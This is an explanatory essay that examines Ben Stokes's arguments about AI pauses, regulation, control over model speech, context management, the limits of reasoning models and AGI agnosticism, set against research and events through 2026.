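Anthropic's delay counts against Stokes's claim that nobody can separate capabilities research from alignment and safety research, because the company could postpone a large training run without postponing its other research. According to a comment by RogerDearnaley under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move would make little sense if the two kinds of research were the same, although discoveries in one can still help the other.

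The estimated effect of the delay better fits Stokes's view that researchers would continue to make progress by other routes. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. The forecasters think this figure is slightly too low, and it is a model's projection, not an observed effect. It also concerns one company, whereas the letter asked every major developer to stop for six months.

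Lifland's other estimates fit "all or none" less well. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The forecasters modelled what would happen if developers kept to such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
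|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The comparison is uneven because a waiting period applies to each successive model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. Still, the larger effects suggest that a partial restriction can have a substantial effect if it covers the activity that drives progress. In 2023 that activity was largely human research and bigger training runs. The waiting period is based on the assumption that AI systems will soon do much of the research.

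Like Stokes, Lifland has a low opinion of narrow pauses, but he draws the opposite conclusion. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China, while Stokes would pause nothing. They disagree about the size of the danger and about whether other countries would comply. Stokes's argument about compliance is the more lasting part of his case, since Amodei also refuses to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

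### The rules he expected

Three months after the letter, Stokes accepted that regulation was coming. He opens *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023), which RealClearBooks excerpted, by predicting that governments will certainly regulate AI because it is so powerful. He also predicts that, because AI is so new, the first rules will be of the "fighting the last war" kind and people will mostly regret them. He did not like most of the people then making the rules, but he saw a rare opportunity because those building AI and writing about it could still set the terms of a debate that he expected to last for generations.

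The prediction that rules would come was correct in Europe, where the AI Act became law in 2024, and in California, which passed a law on frontier developers in 2025. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026.

Some evidence also supports his expectation that early rules would be based on past technology. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. This suited a program for screening job applicants better than a chatbot that people use for almost anything, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has also become dated, because it counts only training operations, and developers now improve results partly by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

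None of this shows that the first rules did more harm than good, as Stokes was certain they would. The Commission can amend the threshold, for instance. His argument from novelty works best against detailed rules that are hard to change, and less well against rules that require developers to test their models and report the results, because ignorance about a technology is a reason to collect information.

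A bill in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan takes this approach. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, describes it as it stood by June 2026. Independent organisations would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

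The piece argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of running the tests itself because "the tests don't exist yet." Stokes had said much the same about GPT-4 and concluded that the pause letter made no sense, whereas the bill's supporters conclude that somebody should develop the tests.

Amodei would also let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The measurement problem that Stokes raised in 2023 therefore remains. Lifland still prefers an imperfect government decision to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

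In *AI Safety*, Stokes proposed continuing to build AI and using it to limit the disorder it creates. This could work against threats that defenders can anticipate, such as phishing. It is weaker against the accidents he says he fears most. One of his examples is a medical model that gets certain drug interactions wrong, causing a slow and mostly invisible disaster. Better software might eventually detect the pattern, but patients would already have died, and the hospital would have had no duty to look for it. This example supports testing such a system before doctors rely on it.

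On 30 June Stokes ran a guest post about risks short of human extinction, *To De-Risk AI, The Government Must Accelerate Knowledge Production*. The proposal in the title is the guest author's.

### Who shapes what a model can say

Stokes's explainers relate more directly to another of his concerns, control over speech. If training deliberately makes some texts more likely than others, somebody has to choose which ones. Stokes raises this issue in the ChatGPT explainer when he asks whether developers should shrink the regions of untrue text. In *AI Safety* he dismisses worries about toxic language as "picayune" and mocks people whose job, as he sees it, is to tell others which words to avoid.

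Stokes bases his case against the pause letter on measurement and enforcement. He does not say there that he opposes AI rules because they would let officials choose what models say, so that motive is an inference. It is a reasonable inference for rules about content, but a limit on computing power would restrict the size of a training run without restricting the model's opinions.

The Blaze's *Regulating AI won't protect Americans* links AI regulation to speech and warns that governments could treat model files as "digital contraband", like pirated films or malware. It expects opponents to argue, among other things, that developers trained the models on copyrighted data and that users can coax hate speech out of them. The focus on files makes sense because nobody can supervise what each user does with a model's weights once a developer has published them.

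Training choices do affect a model's politics. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from different groups. Models tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Governments have also taken an interest, and not only in support of the people Stokes calls language police. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral.

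Without government involvement, a company would still choose the training text and instruct the people who rate the answers. Stokes's concern is therefore a better argument for many competing models, and for making developers disclose how they tune them, than for having no rules. His concern does apply to any power to block a model, because an official could call a model dangerous when the real objection was to its opinions. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep such decisions from being arbitrary or secret.

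## His 2025 guides to context and reasoning, and his doubts about AGI

Stokes published nothing in his newsletter between the end of June 2023 and April 2025, then returned with practical advice instead of policy. In *How to Do Real Work With LLMs, Part 1* (5 April), he granted that flight simulators and Turing tests were "cool" but added that "some of us have real work to do". He published a sequel, *How to Manage Context*, nine days later. Context is the usual word for the text in the token window, and managing it means choosing what the model reads.

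### Saving the plan and starting again

Stokes subtitled the sequel "Of roguelikes and grounding problems". A roguelike is a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and, after each death, starts again in a new one. By June he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files on the user's computer. The newsletter directory Reletter quotes the opening of his June post, in which he says he has spent "many hundreds of dollars" in a "roguelike latent space exploration loop". Along the way he collected product requirements documents, work plans and many revisions.

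In this comparison, each session with the agent is one trip through the dungeon, and the documents are what the player keeps. Suppose a session has reached 150,000 tokens, mostly failed attempts and discarded ideas. The user asks for a 2,000-token plan that records the decisions so far, saves it as a file, and opens a new session with only the plan, so the model has the decisions without the failed attempts and discarded ideas.

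Saved files can also cause problems. In the June post, *Did Claude Code Lose Its Mind, Or Did I Lose Mine?*, Stokes concluded that he and Claude had fallen out of sync and that it was his fault. This can easily happen when a project has many revisions. In a hypothetical example, the first plan for a website has customers log in with a password, the third uses an emailed link, and both files stay in the folder. An agent that reads the first plan will write code that makes no sense to a user who remembers only the third.

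Programmers were naming remedies for this at about the same time, and Willison passed on a list of them that summer. Pruning removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the outdated plan. Summarisation condenses a long history. Quarantine gives a subtask its own thread, which keeps its text out of the main one. Offloading stores information outside the context, as Stokes's documents do. Limiting the number of available tools also helps, since more than about twenty can confuse some models.

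Stokes was generous in taking the blame. Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, agrees that much depends on the user's skill, and calls the work "difficult and unintuitive". By December, a passage on Willison's blog described the programmer's new job as managing context for a well-read junior developer who forgets all but the last hour. The programmer who writes as Glyph is less forgiving of the tools. In *What Is Code Review For?*, he argues that adding ever more instructions to a file and treating it as the model's memory "just doesn't work". He considers context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up, close to fundamental, and recommends automatic tests that catch each known mistake.

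Both sides are partly right about the website. The user left the old plan in the folder, but a competent colleague would have noticed the two contradictory plans and asked about them. A login test would have caught the error regardless of who was to blame, so Glyph's advice is the safer of the two for important work.

### What written steps add

In *The Reasoning Revolution In AI* (5 May), Stokes traced a line from the mathematician Claude Shannon's work in the late 1940s to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In 1948 Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one, which is next-token prediction with one word of context.

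R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?* (Breunig, 2025) reports that o1 scored six times higher than GPT-4o on competition mathematics and eight times higher on coding challenges. Developers train such models largely on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

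This fits the account of probabilities in Stokes's ChatGPT explainer, because the steps are also tokens, and every token changes the probabilities for the next. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time when it answers a problem at once. When it writes its working first, the working is sound in 80% of attempts. It answers correctly 95% of the time after sound working and 10% of the time after bad working, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, or 78%. The improvement comes from better context, which the model generated itself, since its weights are the same in both cases.

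### The limits of internal state

Stokes's *The Latent State Window and the Limits of Reasoning in LLMs* (5 July) covers recent research on where this stops working. The "latent state window" seems to be a counterpart to the token window that limits what a model can keep track of internally, without writing it down.

The network's structure does set such a limit. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Work on a later token can use what lower layers computed for earlier ones, but only the token the program has just chosen returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. The number of layers therefore caps how many steps a model can take in sequence before it has to write something. Two steps are easy, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". But if each of sixty layers could follow one swap in a shell game, the model would lose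 track of the ball after sixty swaps unless it noted the position along the way.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning steps a model writes as stored state, not as an explanation. Their plain-language version compares the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds. This exaggerates a little, because the software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. But a computer could rebuild all of those results from the text, so the text still carries everything that lasts. The steps can also be useful to the model without being an accurate account of how it reached its answer, much as a person's jottings may help them with a sum but mean nothing to anyone else.

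Width, the amount of information a model can move accurately between tokens, matters as well as depth. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) trace many failures to this limit in *Lost in Transmission*. For example, deciding whether a route connects two points in a network is hard because the model must combine facts from all over the input. They prove that breaking such a problem into written steps can make it easy in their theoretical model of how information moves between tokens.

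However, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that extended reasoning can make a model worse at tracking an exact state through many changes. This is partly because errors accumulate. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error and about a 13% chance of completing two hundred. If the error rate rises to 2% in the second hundred, because there is more text to keep track of, the chance of completing all two hundred without an error falls to about 5%. Guo and colleagues find this faster kind of decline. They also derive an upper bound on how much state a model can track, which only doubles when the size of each attention head (the component that moves information between tokens) quadruples. They recommend handing exact work to a tool, such as an ordinary program.

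Engineers may also loosen the limit by changing the network. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) presents a design that carries internal state forward from one token to the next instead of discarding it.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the most debated study of these limits, came out a month before Stokes's July post. In it, Apple researchers compared reasoning models with standard versions given the same amount of computing power. They used four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The standard models did better on easy puzzles and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both collapsed on hard ones.

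One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

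| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed, at an assumed 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Critics focused on the last column. The consultancy post *The Real Illusion in Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" Paper* points out that the models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, so none could have written out the answer for fifteen disks. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain failures at around ten disks, where the answer would have fitted within the limit several times over. The Apple paper's abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, adds that the models' effort rose as the puzzles got harder and then fell, although they had tokens left.

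Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, has a better explanation for that drop. When a puzzle needs a thousand moves, a model often writes that listing them by hand is impractical and looks for a shortcut. Goedecke does not believe that language models lead to superintelligence, so he had no stake in defending them. If he is right, the result partly measures persistence. Most people would also give up, and a programmer would write the three-step method above as a few lines of code and run it. The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools, but weak evidence about whether they could reason.

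### An agnostic with a sceptic's habits

Stokes gave his view of AGI two months later, on 15 September, in *Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.) He writes that when people ask him whether either is imminent, he always says he is "extremely skeptical". He then calls this answer more "tribal".

Scepticism about AGI is easy to confuse with agnosticism. A sceptic thinks AGI is unlikely to come soon and might put the chance at 3% within five years, whereas an agnostic gives no such figure. Stokes says he does not know whether AGI is possible or when it might come, and that "neither does anyone else". When he admits that the sceptical answer is tribal, he presumably means that it tells the listener whose side he is on. He had sorted the debate into camps in 2023, so he knew how people would hear that answer.

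Stokes is agnostic about AGI and, with some exceptions, does not "tend to get worked up about it". In June 2025 he and Julie Fredrickson, an investor, spoke at the Doomer Optimism Campout in Story, Wyoming, and they later published an edited version of the talk as *Be Not Afraid: Gods, Monsters, and Generative AI*. They offered what he calls "AI whitepills", internet slang for reasons to be hopeful, to an audience of farmers, academics and dissidents. Some of them admired "Uncle Ted", Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial technology. Stokes was not neutral about the social harms of AI products. That April he had defended Cluely, a start-up that advertised its AI assistant as a way to cheat, on the ground that cheating is sometimes good. He was also building his own AI company.

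Calming such an audience is reasonable if its fears concern gods and monsters. But *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that doom and optimism both focus on AGI, while generative AI brings profound challenges without it by making difficult and scarce things easy and abundant. A reader who accepts this has less reason to dread superintelligence and more reason to worry about the software already on sale. Stokes expressed a similar worry in 2023, when he said he feared accidents with poorly understood models.

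### What 2026 did to each position

According to Reletter's listing, the AGI post was still the newest on his newsletter about seven months later, in the spring of 2026, so he had not revised it there. The strongest evidence against the sceptical answer came afterwards.

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This matters for research on models' limits because the checker rejects a bad step before the next one can build on it, so errors don't accumulate as they do when a model makes a thousand unaided moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

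Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose just as abruptly. This test puts a program into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the program has to work out the goal and rules by acting. Humans could solve all the environments when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. The September figures come from AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the November figures are ARC Prize's, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

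| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September adapter preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next, and the same model scored 37 points higher as a result. This supports Stokes's advice that results depend on context as well as on the model. It also makes a single score weak evidence of ability unless one knows how much of its earlier work the model could keep.

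A sceptic could still point out that both results come from tasks with a clear measure of success. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and a program either reaches an environment's goal or doesn't. Much scientific research has no such check, because researchers have to judge noisy results and decide which experiments are worth running.

Together, these results make it hard to stay "extremely skeptical that we're close" to AGI in general, though they leave room for doubt about particular abilities. Agnosticism is easier to defend, partly because it makes no predictions. It gained some support in September, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society notes, and both lead companies that profit from the excitement. If the people closest to the technology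 can't say what would count as AGI, Stokes is right to distrust confident predictions of when it will arrive.

### Whether not knowing is a reason to relax

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not by itself justify unconcern, because someone who is unsure cannot assume it is far off any more than that it is near. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz says that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do, and someone with no view on that has no more reason to be calm than to be alarmed.

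A forecaster can also be very unsure and still give numbers. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These dates span eighteen years, so the forecast is not very confident, but it is enough to plan with.

How much precaution makes sense depends on its price. A measure is worth taking if

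probability of disaster × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the measure.

If the harm is 1,000 units, a measure would prevent a tenth of it, and an agnostic accepts any probability from 1% to 50%, the measure's expected benefit is between 1 and 50 units. A safety test with a downside of half a unit is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so the agnostic can support it without settling on a probability. A long halt with a downside of 20 units is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%, and the agnostic takes no position on whether it is. Stokes could fairly reply that the figures are guesses and that fear also does harm, though this reply is stronger against the halt than against the test.

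Some people who doubt that AGI is near still worry about it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He still aims to reduce existential risk, and he thinks others working on it neglect plans that would help only if AGI takes longer. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

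Waiting for the uncertainty to clear may also be risky. Alexander expects AI to move quickly from expert level to surpassing the best humans, as it did in chess and Go. In most of the futures he considers, this happens before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, an agnostic would have little time left to act after seeing convincing evidence.
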